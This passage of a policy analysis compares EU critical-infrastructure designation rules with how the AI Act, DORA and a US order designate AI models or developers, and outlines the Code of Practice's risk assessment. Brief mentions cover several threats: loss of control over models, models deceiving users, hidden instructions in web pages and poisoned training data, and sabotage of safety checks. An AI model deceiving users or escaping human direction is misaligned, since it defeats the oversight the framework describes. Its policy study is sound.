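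Niemi and Sill Torres cite research on the Nordic countries, which had already based their policies on vital functions of society and then identified the infrastructure that supports them. The directive's division into sectors was awkward for governments with such systems because a single function, such as keeping homes supplied with energy, can involve power companies, railways and telecommunications.

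The Commission tried to correct several of these faults in 2013 without changing the law. A majority of stakeholders considered the directive essential, and the Commission expected that replacing it so soon would be politically difficult and economically expensive. For a pilot, it chose four cross-border networks whose operators were willing to take part: Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic; the satellite navigation system Galileo; the electricity transmission grid; and the gas transmission network. Officials would help the operators examine how failures spread between sectors and countries.

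The new approach had only a limited effect in the member states, and the European Commission later said this was because the approach was voluntary. By 2020 officials still could not tell whether governments had designated the air traffic control and energy transmission sites that the whole continent relied on.

### The replacement the Commission chose, and its cost

In 2020 Commission officials compared four options. The first was to add voluntary measures to the old directive, and the second was to revise it and extend it to more sectors. The third was a new law on critical entities, meaning organisations that provide essential services. The fourth would have added an EU agency, binding methods for assessing risk, and inspections by European officials.

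*Improving the resilience of critical entities* (Tuominen, 2021), an appraisal for the European Parliament's research service, describes how officials chose among the options. A revised version of the old directive would have covered around 1,200 operators and kept the talks between governments over each asset. The officials rated it the least efficient option because it would have required a lot of administrative work to benefit few companies.

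The officials judged that the fourth option, a central agency, would probably be the most effective, but they preferred the third. Governments and operators considered the agency too intrusive, and the officials concluded that European inspections would interfere too much with the states' own responsibility for security. Europe rejected the centralised model for these reasons and because of its cost.

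The officials put the number of critical entities at about 5,000. They estimated that writing the first resilience plans and risk assessments would cost these entities €98 million to €117 million in total, or roughly €20,000 to €23,000 each. Regular updates would cost a further €37.5 million to €72 million, or roughly €7,500 to €14,400 each.

These figures are rough. The cost tables attached to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2020) rely on partial estimates from some governments, because states and operators were reluctant to share data on a sensitive subject. The tables cover paperwork, consultations and oversight, but do not separately list the backup generators or spare parts a plan might require. An average also doesn't show how costs differ between a municipal waterworks and a national grid company.

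The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave the draft a positive opinion with reservations. It asked how a system that left designation to governments would make them consider cross-border dependencies. This had been the main weakness of the old regime, and the new law only partly fixes it. The Board also asked for a better justification for rejecting the centralised option, which scored higher on everything except proportionality.

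### How the CER Directive works

Directive (EU) 2022/2557, the CER Directive, replaced the old regime in October 2024. It covers eleven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food. Its legal basis is the EU's power to regulate the internal market, which requires only a qualified majority of governments.

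Under the text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)829* (2022), each government had, as a first step, to adopt a national strategy and complete a risk assessment by 17 January 2026. The assessment must cover accidents, natural disasters, health emergencies and hostile acts, along with how sectors depend on each other and on suppliers abroad. Unlike the ECI Directive, the law also counts likelihood as part of risk.

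Governments then had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities. An organisation qualifies if it provides an essential service, if it operates and has its infrastructure in the country, and if an incident would significantly disrupt that service or others that rely on it. To judge significance, officials consider:

- how many people use the service, and which other sectors need it
- how severe the disruption would be and how long it would last
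- the organisation's market share
- the area affected, including areas across a border
- whether users have an alternative.

Under these rules, Austria could identify the operator of the Baumgarten gas hub based solely on the hub's importance to Austria. It could also consider harm to Italy, and would not need Italy's agreement. The two-state test no longer applies, so officials do not have to prove harm to another country before an operator is required to prepare a plan.

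The government must notify an entity within a month of identifying it. The entity has nine months from then to assess its risks, using the state's findings, and its other duties begin a month after that. It must take measures to prevent incidents, protect its sites, limit damage, recover the service and manage risks from its staff. Recovery includes finding alternative supply chains. The entity must set out these measures in a resilience plan or an equivalent document. It must normally send the authorities a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours.

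National authorities can inspect sites, demand audits and order an entity to correct failings. The new directive also requires each state to have penalties that are effective, proportionate and dissuasive, but leaves the amounts to national law. The ECI Directive required no penalties.

A separate category covers entities that provide the same or a similar essential service to or in at least six member states. The Commission had proposed a threshold of more than a third of member states, which would have meant at least ten. Baumgarten is a borderline case because the 2017 explosion there disrupted gas flows to four countries, which makes five with Austria and six if supplies to Germany count.

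For entities in this category, the Commission can organise an advisory mission, in which experts visit the entity and assess its measures. The Commission then gives an opinion on whether the entity is meeting its obligations and what it could improve. If another country requests the mission, or the Commission acts on its own initiative, the state that identified the entity has to agree, so Austria could refuse a mission to an Austrian entity that Italy had requested.

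The Commission also still lacks information. Governments send it the number of critical entities in each sector and any thresholds they used, which they may present in aggregated form. They generally do not have to name the entities. The guidelines on identifying entities are not binding, and the common template for reporting national risks is voluntary.

Governments have been slow to implement the 2022 directive. Most had yet to do so in September 2025, almost a year after the deadline, according to Agence Europe's *Critical infrastructures; Commission publishes guidelines to help Member States implement 2022 directive*. Germany was still behind in January 2026, according to Table.Media's *Protecting critical infrastructure* (2026), and Wavestone's *CER Directive* (2026) found very uneven progress across Europe that month.

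The CER Directive is better designed than its predecessor, but there is no record yet of whether it makes services more reliable. Even a government that met every deadline would have few results by December 2026. If it identified a company on the last permitted day and notified it a month later, the company's risk assessment would be due in May 2027 and its remaining duties would begin in June. The first summary reports on incidents are due in July 2028.

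### What happened when governments listed essential services

The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Directive of 2016, an earlier cybersecurity law, gives some idea of what to expect. It too asked governments to identify operators of essential services, in seven sectors. NIS dealt with cyber threats to a company's networks, while the ECI Directive dealt mainly with physical threats to particular sites. An electricity supplier could fall under both, with NIS covering its communications and the ECI Directive covering its power station.

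The results varied widely between countries. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)546* (2019) shows that governments listed between 12 and 87 essential services each, and that the number had little relation to the country's size. Estonia put the whole electricity sector under one heading, while Bulgaria listed production, distribution, transmission and the electricity market separately. According to Agence Europe's *Commission is doing its best to monitor network security directive*, the number of operators ranged from 20 in one country to 10,897 in another.

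The Commission struggled to investigate the differences. Only 15 governments had sent substantial data by the November 2018 deadline, and the Commission began formal proceedings against six governments the following summer. Governments did not have to name the operators, so the Commission could not check whether similar companies had received the same treatment.

Several authorities told the Commission that operators were less open when the regulator for their own sector collected the information, because they feared it would use the information against them in other matters. But sector regulators usually understood the business better than a central office did.

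There is better evidence that NIS changed what companies did. Niemi and Sill Torres cite a survey of 947 organisations, about 67% of which had invested in security because of the directive. The median investment was €40,000, and almost half of the organisations thought the law had significantly improved their security. These are companies' own judgements, but they come from a large group that had been subject to the rules. A law with uneven coverage can evidently still lead many of the companies it reaches to spend money.

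The NIS Directive's successor, NIS2, largely dropped case-by-case identification. It generally applies to every medium-sized or larger organisation in the listed sectors, along with some smaller ones that are especially important. A company can work out from its size and line of business whether the law covers it. This removes much of the arbitrariness, but it also brings in many organisations whose failure would have little effect abroad.

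The CER Directive relies on NIS2 to cover digital infrastructure and on a separate law to cover banking and financial market infrastructure. Governments must still identify critical entities in all three sectors, but the CER duties to assess risks and write a resilience plan do not apply to those entities unless national law provides otherwise.

### Designating technology companies at European level

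That law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), contains the closest European precedent for designating AI developers. It has applied since January 2025. Most of it concerns how banks, insurers and other financial companies manage technology failures, but it also lets EU authorities designate the technology suppliers on which the financial system depends.

The EU supervisory authorities for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets make the decision together. They use registers in which financial companies record their technology contracts, so they can see which companies depend on which suppliers without relying on the suppliers to volunteer. This solves a problem that undermined the ECI Directive, under which officials tried to infer dependence from an asset's importance in its home country.

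The authorities apply four criteria. They consider how a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, given the number of its financial customers and the value of their assets. They also consider whether those customers include banks that are important to the financial system, how far customers rely on the supplier for critical functions, and how hard the supplier would be to replace. The Commission published detailed indicators for these criteria in 2024, whereas the ECI thresholds were secret.

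A supplier learns of its proposed designation and has six weeks to respond. A company the authorities have left out can ask to be designated. Suppliers that serve customers in only one member state are exempt if those customers operate only there. This keeps a cross-border element in the test without requiring governments to negotiate with each other.

On 18 November 2025 the authorities published their first list of 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the software companies SAP and Oracle, the data centre operator Equinix, and Bloomberg. Publishing the list is another break with the older regime, though it reveals little because it was already well known that banks use companies such as Microsoft.

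One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each designated company. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If a company refuses to supply information or admit inspectors, it faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The authority cannot fine a company merely for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can require banks to suspend or end their use of the company's services.

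Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the 2025 list. Google and Microsoft were listed because they supply technology to financial firms, not because they develop AI models. If a bank uses a model through a cloud company, the registers may mainly record the bank as that company's customer, with the developer further down the supply chain. DORA could cover an AI developer once enough of the financial system relied on it and had no easy substitute. The developer of a very capable model with few financial customers would not be covered, even if the model were dangerous.

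## Which AI models or developers would be designated

DORA covers an AI developer only if financial companies depend on it, so a general scheme for AI would need its own way of deciding which developers to designate. A hypothetical case shows how the 2008 procedure would decide. An American company offers an AI assistant with 40 million users in the EU. Hospitals, banks and ministries have built the assistant into their software, and it runs in data centres in Ireland, Sweden and Virginia.

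### A popular assistant under the 2008 rules

The ECI Directive's four-step procedure would have stopped at the first step for AI, because the directive had sectoral criteria only for energy and transport. Ministers would have needed new criteria to extend it to AI. For gas, officials could use the diameter of a pipeline, since a wider pipe carries more gas and its loss causes a bigger shortage. Possible equivalents for AI include computing power, test scores and user numbers, and each would produce a different list of models or developers.

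With criteria in place, officials would have asked whether the assistant was critical infrastructure located in a member state. Baumgarten is indisputably in Austria, but the assistant's weights are on servers in three countries, and the company can send a German user's request to any of them. Officials could have designated the Irish data centre, but its loss might only have slowed the service while servers in Sweden and Virginia took over the traffic. If the company had served everyone from Virginia, officials would have had nothing in the EU to designate, even though users might have noticed no difference. The regime also relied on a host government to open talks and check the security plan, and the assistant might have had no host government.

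The assistant would also have had to be essential to vital functions of society. It may be essential for a hospital that uses it to sort urgent referrals, but it is not for someone who uses it to write emails.

Officials also had to consider alternatives, which would have been a serious obstacle to designating an AI assistant. A person who loses one assistant can switch to a rival's the same day, which a household cannot do when its gas pipeline fails. Hospitals would find switching harder, since staff would have to test another model and adapt their software to it. Rivals might also lack the computing capacity for millions of new users, or might depend on the same cloud company and fail at the same time. Officials who examined one assistant at a time could have declined to designate each one because the others existed, even if society could not manage with none of them.

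The assistant would have passed the two-state test easily. At Baumgarten, the test made officials look at each country separately, because Italy suffered badly in 2017 while Austria coped. If the assistant's users are distributed in line with population, about one person in eleven uses it in every member state, so an outage that seriously affected France would very probably affect Poland and Portugal too. Raising the minimum to six states, as the CER Directive does for its special category, would hardly shorten the list. The two-state test would exclude an assistant built for Hungarian town halls, but it would not help officials choose among the large international services.

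Most of the decision would therefore have depended on the cross-cutting criteria. Casualties would be hard to show unless emergency services had come to rely on the assistant. To illustrate the economic criterion with invented figures, suppose that 10 million people use the assistant at work, that it saves each of them 20 minutes a day, and that an hour of their work is worth €36. An outage would then cost 10 million × ⅓ × €36, or €120 million a day. If three-quarters of those people could switch to a rival immediately, the cost would fall to €30 million a day, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption about switching. Governments would then have compared the result with a secret threshold they had agreed for this one case.

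The calculation also covers only the harm from losing the assistant, so it would exclude the harm from a cyberattack that the assistant helped someone to plan.

Even clearly meeting the designation criteria would only have led to talks between governments. Ireland, as a likely host country, would have had to negotiate with up to 26 other governments and could still have refused designation.

### How the AI Act designates models

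The AI Act avoids the problem of location by applying to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company or its servers are. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the rules on designation are unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text.

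Designation depends on systemic risk, as defined in Article 3. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for example from a developer to businesses that build on its model and then to their customers.

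This definition is relative as well as broad. A model that matched the leaders two years ago may no longer do so, even though its capabilities have not changed. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds uncertainty about systemic risk into the law as a flexible legal category rather than resolving it. In practice, a single threshold removes most of the uncertainty for developers, because the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total.

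Developers can choose how to estimate that total, and the European Commission offers two approaches. The first is based on the model's architecture, and a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (a number adjusted in training) for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. The second is based on the hardware. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 30 days, would carry out about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations.

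A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. It can usually tell early because it must reserve computing power before a large training run. The Commission also expects an estimate before such a run starts. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, another law firm's guide, reprints the Act's explanation of the deadline. Early notice matters especially for models that a developer plans to release as open source, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release.

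The provider can use the notification to argue that its model is an exception, for instance by showing that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument and end only if the Commission accepts it. Safeguards generally do not qualify a model for an exception. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may make its risk acceptable, but the Commission still treats it as a model with systemic risk. Under the 2008 guidelines, officials were similarly meant to ignore fences and firewalls when judging an asset's importance.

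The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. This power covers developers that fail to notify. It also covers models below the compute threshold whose capabilities or impact equal those of the leaders. Under Annex XIII, the Commission must then take into account:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
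- the computation used in training, or its estimated cost, duration or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results in tests of capability, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach among businesses
- the number of registered end users.

Only the criterion on business reach includes a figure. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption supports designation but does not trigger it automatically. The annex's criteria omit how far those businesses depend on the model and how hard it would be to replace, although the authorities consider both under DORA. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider such a designation after six months.

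The hypothetical assistant would probably come under these rules without a count of its users. If its model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the duties would apply directly, and Ireland could not veto them. If the model took less computation to train, the Commission would have to justify designating it under Annex XIII, where 40 million users would count heavily.

The Act would designate the model behind the assistant, and the company could replace that model overnight. The company could also send simple questions to a small model and difficult ones to a large model, and then only the large one might carry the extra duties. To keep the rules workable, the Commission treats all versions that one provider develops from the same large initial training run as one model, even if the provider sells a later version under a new name. Modifications by other companies follow separate rules.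 The Commission accepts that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release is legally a new model.

An EU-wide threshold is faster and more consistent than the 2008 procedure, whose separate decisions took years and could give identical sites a different status on either side of a border. A model that crosses the threshold has the same status throughout the EU from that day. But the compute figure doesn't show who relies on the model. Under the 2008 procedure, officials discussing Baumgarten could at least have considered how much gas Italy had in storage.

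The EU rules also apply only once a model is placed on the market, so earlier research, testing and development are outside the Act. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market at least when the model is essential to a product or service for others in the EU, or affects the rights of people there. A developer that used a powerful model in California only to speed up its own research could argue that neither condition applied.

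Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has done so. Its press release on the start of enforcement that August, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), lists more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, but no designated models. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral among the developers that the general-purpose rules would affect, but that was the newspaper's description and not an official designation.

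### Compute as the criterion

Critics of the threshold disagree with the Commission about what a regulator should measure. The table applies four possible criteria to hypothetical models. The spending test in the last column comes from an American proposal to regulate developers instead of models.

| Illustrative model | Over 10²⁵ operations | Matches the most advanced models | At least 10,000 EU business users | Developer spends over $1 billion a year on AI research |
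|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model behind a popular assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small reasoning model from a large company | No | In mathematics and coding | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking specialist offered to 50 partners | Yes | In cybersecurity | No | Yes |
| Cheaply trained model from a new company | No | Yes | No | No |
| Three-year-old model still in wide use | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

All four criteria include the main model behind the assistant, so the dispute is about the less obvious cases. A compute threshold misses the small reasoning model and the cheaply trained one, but includes the old model that others have surpassed.

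*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, uses a California bill to show how a threshold based on training compute can miss capable models. The bill, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That count leaves out the computing power a model uses later, when it answers questions. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem before answering and does better on many tasks when it has more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold.

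They also doubt that regulators can define training compute clearly. Officials must decide whether to count work that is repeated when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, learning that may continue after a model's release, and computation used by one model to discover a better design for another, which then needs far less. If states decide differently, the same model could be subject to the rules in one and exempt in another. Companies would also have a reason to keep their totals just below the threshold.

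The Commission has settled some of these questions. If a developer trains a model on text that another model wrote, it must count the computation used to write the text, unless the text is publicly accessible. The developer does not have to count the computation used to train the other model. This rule is workable, but it can have the odd result that a developer that generated text privately has a higher total than one that trained on identical text it found online.

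Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that a fixed threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models as computing becomes cheaper, leaving a small regulator with less attention for each. They add that no research had shown models above 10²⁶ operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of the bill mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to identify the next generation of models.

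These criticisms are weaker against the AI Act than against the California bill. The Commission can designate a capable model below the compute threshold, and the provider of an unremarkable model above it can contest the classification. Compute is also more practical than the other technical criteria because a developer can estimate it before training begins. It works reasonably well as a first filter, but the Commission has to find small, capable models itself.

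The Commission must also change the threshold when technical progress requires it. In May 2026 the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the figure as under review, and at the end of July the Act still set it at 10²⁵. A higher threshold would remove some old models from the list and save the AI Office work, but the small reasoning model would be even further below it.

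The Commission has requested research on other measures. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre published six studies by outside experts. They covered compute thresholds, identifying high-impact capabilities, reach as a criterion for systemic risk, classifying general-purpose models, deciding when a modified model counts as new, and using safety benchmarks to evaluate systemic risk. The expert work also informed the Commission's guidelines for providers. So far, compute is still the only measure that triggers the extra duties without a separate assessment or decision.

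### Capability and the American designation

Capability is the criterion closest to what the AI Act is meant to identify. A capability test would include the small reasoning model and the cheaply trained one, and could leave out the old model. But a developer can't run the test until it has a model to test, and the result may depend on how much computing power and which tools the model has during the test.

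Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if finding a model dangerous brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for dangers. Governments and the public rely heavily on the large developers to investigate their own models and could lose information they need. Researchers also disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. One purpose of regulation is to gather evidence on those questions, so Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unwise to require the answers before the rules can apply.

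The United States adopted a capability test in June 2026, though for a voluntary scheme. The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. It also told them to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models reach that level after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

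A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the standard. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The two sides can also choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, and it does not require a risk assessment. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

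Outsiders cannot tell how selective the designation is. The framework met its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). That month, the NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies either (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and Conner reported in mid-October that it remained unclear which models it covered.

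European governments also kept their ECI thresholds secret for security reasons. The American government may have a similar reason, since publishing a hacking test might reveal what its agencies know or allow developers to train their models around it. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check whether officials treat similar models alike. It also means that an American developer has to ask the government whether its model meets the threshold, whereas a European developer can estimate from its own records whether it will cross 10²⁵ operations.

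The American test is also narrow. It would probably include the hacking specialist in the table, even though it has only 50 partners. A model that was unusually good at designing dangerous viruses but had modest hacking skills would not qualify on cyber capability. The number of people who relied on a model would not matter either, so the invented assistant would be a covered frontier model only if its model could reach the required level in hacking.

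### Reach

User numbers are closer to the traditional idea of critical infrastructure, because they suggest how many people an outage would affect. They also matter when a model malfunctions but keeps running. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies use. Even if the model had no unusual capabilities, an attacker could cause failures across the economy by hiding instructions in web pages that the system reads or planting harmful material in its training data.

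The number of users is a poor measure of dependence. A design studio that opens the assistant twice a month counts as one business user, the same as a hospital that runs its admissions through it. The threshold of 10,000 business users is also low for an economy with tens of millions of businesses, and a moderately successful product could reach it. DORA's registers of technology contracts are better evidence of dependence, but no equivalent register covers AI use across the economy.

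Reach also tends to become clear only after release, too late to require a pre-release assessment. Relying on reach would miss the hacking specialist, even though its 50 partners might include someone careless or dishonest. Reach is an unreliable measure for open-weight models, because people can download and run them without registering with the developer. It makes sense for the Commission to consider reach alongside capability, as Annex XIII requires, because reach alone would only identify popular products.

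### Designating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these measurements by regulating the company. In their sample law, a "covered frontier developer" is one that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration. A law could use spending on computing power instead, or require a company to meet two conditions.

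The main argument for designating developers rather than individual models is that many of the dangers do not come from a single model. A foreign government could steal a secret training method that a company failed to protect, and use it to build its own powerful model. An employee might sabotage the systems that check models for dangerous behaviour. A company might also run dozens of small models together, each below any threshold, or use a model internally that it never sells. Rules that apply to one model at a time may not cover any of these cases.

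They compare AI developers with banks. The risk from a financial product can change overnight if the bank that issued it is badly run, so regulators supervise the whole institution. A medicine that has left the factory usually does not become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does later, so regulators can approve it as a product. A hosted AI model is more like the financial product, since the developer can change it at any time and has to keep watching for new attacks.

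European law gives this argument some support, since the CER Directive moved the duties from assets to organisations and DORA also designates companies. A company is also easier to find than a model because it has a legal address and accounts.

NIS2 is a less encouraging precedent, because its simple size rule also covers many organisations of little importance abroad. A spending threshold of $1 billion would limit that problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, and a high threshold would spare start-ups the cost of compliance. The threshold could still include a company that spent heavily but produced mediocre models.

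Failing to designate a dangerous company would be a more serious error. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that better algorithms and automated research could reduce the computation needed for a powerful model, but these advances would also reduce the money needed. A new company could then reach the frontier for less than $1 billion, like the developer of the cheaply trained model in the table. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect lawmakers to revise a spending threshold less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than the leading models. That is plausible as long as frontier training remains expensive.

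Spending is also hard to measure. The sample law counts spending on work intended to produce models that reason or adapt at least as well as a typical human. A large technology company would have to decide which of its research projects had that aim, and how to divide the cost of chips that serve customers during the day and train models at night. Accountants routinely answer such questions, but a company near the spending threshold would have the same incentive to choose a favourable answer as a developer near 10²⁵ operations.

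The trigger for designation and the duties that follow can apply to different things. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a powerful model could trigger rules for the whole company. The AI Act already does this in part by requiring the provider of a model with systemic risk to secure the model's physical infrastructure as well. Anthropic's proposal to Congress requires a company to meet both a computing threshold and a financial one, and California's law similarly combines computing and revenue thresholds. Requiring both keeps the list short, but a company can avoid designation by falling below either threshold.

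The criteria in Annex XIII do not include the developer's size, and the Commission can designate only models. A company that kept its strongest model for internal research and sold only weaker ones in Europe might therefore have nothing the Commission could designate. A spending threshold for developers would cover that company.

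## What a security plan for an AI developer would contain

Under the ECI Directive, designation led to a security plan covering the operator's important assets, the risks to them and its countermeasures. The EU AI Act already places comparable duties on providers of models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

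Article 55 is about as short as Annex II of the directive. The detail is in the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose Safety and Security chapter runs to 40 pages. Providers can use the Code to show that they comply until Europe publishes a harmonised standard, meaning a technical standard written at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither has to show the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

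### How the two sets of requirements match

The table sets each line of Annex II beside the nearest duty in Article 55 and the closest part of the Code.

| Annex II of the ECI Directive | Article 55 of the AI Act | Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Important assets | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | A description of each model version, and a register of every device that stores unreleased weights |
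| Existing and planned security solutions | No separate duty | A description of current and planned measures in the safety framework |
| Major threat scenarios | Assess possible systemic risks and their sources | Scenarios for each systemic risk |
| Vulnerability of each asset | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Tests of capabilities, propensities and safeguards |
| Potential impact | Assess possible systemic risks | An estimate of the probability and severity of harm |
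| Choice and priority of countermeasures | Reduce systemic risks | A decision on whether the risk is acceptable, and further safeguards if it is not |
| Permanent measures | Ensure adequate cybersecurity | Access controls, encryption, staff training, monitoring |
| Graduated measures | Reduce systemic risks | Safeguards set in advance for each risk tier |

An AI developer's security plan would list its models and the places where it stores their weights, much as a gas company's plan lists its control rooms and pipeline junctions.

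Vulnerability has a less exact equivalent in the Code. At a gas hub, it means how easily a bomb, a flood or a faulty seal could stop the flow of gas. Most of the Code's analysis concerns harm that the model could do to other people, so a developer has to examine what the model can do, what it tends to do (its propensities, such as deceiving users), and how easily someone could get around its safeguards.

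Graduated measures also work differently for an AI developer. The operator at Baumgarten could have added patrols after a warning and withdrawn them once the threat had passed. A developer adds measures when its model becomes more capable and has less reason to withdraw them later, because the model keeps its new capabilities.

Annex II did not require operators to estimate probabilities or decide whether the remaining risk was tolerable. A gas operator could record a serious danger, list a countermeasure and carry on, whether or not the countermeasure was enough. A signatory of the Code, by contrast, commits to going ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

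The Code has rough counterparts to the security liaison officer and the rule on equivalent plans. A large company can meet part of the Code by making a senior executive responsible for monitoring systemic risk, as long as that person does not also run research or product development. A developer can also skip outside testing and some updates for a model that is no more capable than one it has already assessed and that raises no new dangers.

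### From the safety framework to the model report

The process begins with a company-wide safety framework. In it, the signatory explains how it assesses and limits systemic risks, when it will run quick tests during development, who is responsible for what, and whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model. The signatory must reassess the framework at least once a year and include any occasions on which it failed to follow its own rules.

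Much of the framework depends on risk tiers. For each risk, the company defines tiers of danger by measurable model capabilities and outlines the safeguards each tier would require. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so the company has always planned for the next one. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this timing as an advantage because a company has to decide which capabilities would be unacceptable before it is about to release a model that has them.

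The company must also forecast when it will first have a model in a higher tier than any of its models has reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain its assumptions. For example, it might put the chance of reaching the next cyber tier at 20% within six months and 60% within a year. Officials could use the forecast to prepare and later compare it with what happened. Annex II had no equivalent, because a gas hub changes little from year to year. Companies have some reason to forecast late dates, because an early date raises questions about whether their safeguards will be ready.

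The next step is to identify the risks of a particular model. The developer searches for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Whatever that search finds, it must also analyse four risks that the Code specifies:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, if the model makes them easier or more damaging
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
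- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

Outages, which the ECI Directive mainly addresses, are not among the four risks. A developer might still include them after the wider search for risks, since the Code lists risks to critical sectors as an example of what to look for.

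The developer then writes scenarios for each risk and analyses them using tests of the model and general evidence, such as records of past incidents and interviews with experts. It works out how the harm might come about and estimates how likely and severe it would be. It continues to collect evidence after release. Under the Code, 20 business days is an appropriate time for a team to design, run and analyse its tests for most risks and methods.

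After the analysis, the company compares the results with its tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed an ability, the model improves later or the safeguards fail. If the risk is too high, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The Code separates safety measures from security measures, which protect the model from theft and tampering. Safety measures include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, and giving access only to vetted users at first. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. According to CSIS, the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. Limiting access is a graduated measure of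 the kind Annex II described, although the model's own ability triggered it.

Finally, the developer explains its decision to the AI Office in a model report. The report must justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions in which the justification would fail. It must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials do not have to rely on the company's interpretation. The developer must also outline how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. Such a report would be far more informative than the minimum plan under Annex II.

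### A novice and a cyberattack

Suppose the company behind the assistant with 40 million EU users considers a scenario in which a person with no technical training uses the assistant to help break into a hospital's computers and demands a ransom. The scenario belongs under cyber offence because the Code includes in that category making attacks much easier for malicious people to carry out. One attack on one hospital may not be a systemic risk, but the same model is available to everyone else who might try.

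The company would have to describe the attacker's skills and resources, the likely target, and the kinds of help the model could provide. It would also have to say what the attacker could achieve without the model, since only the difference is due to the model. An uplift study can measure that difference by comparing people who have the model with similar people who have only ordinary tools. Researchers can run the study on a simulated network to avoid harming anyone.

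A simple estimate of the extra damage in a year multiplies four quantities:

expected extra damage = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × increase in the chance of success × damage per successful attack

The figures below are invented.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High | Possible evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Novices who try in a year | 40 | 400 | 4,000 | Blocked requests, police records |
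| Share who get past the safeguards | 1% | 5% | 20% | Adversarial testing |
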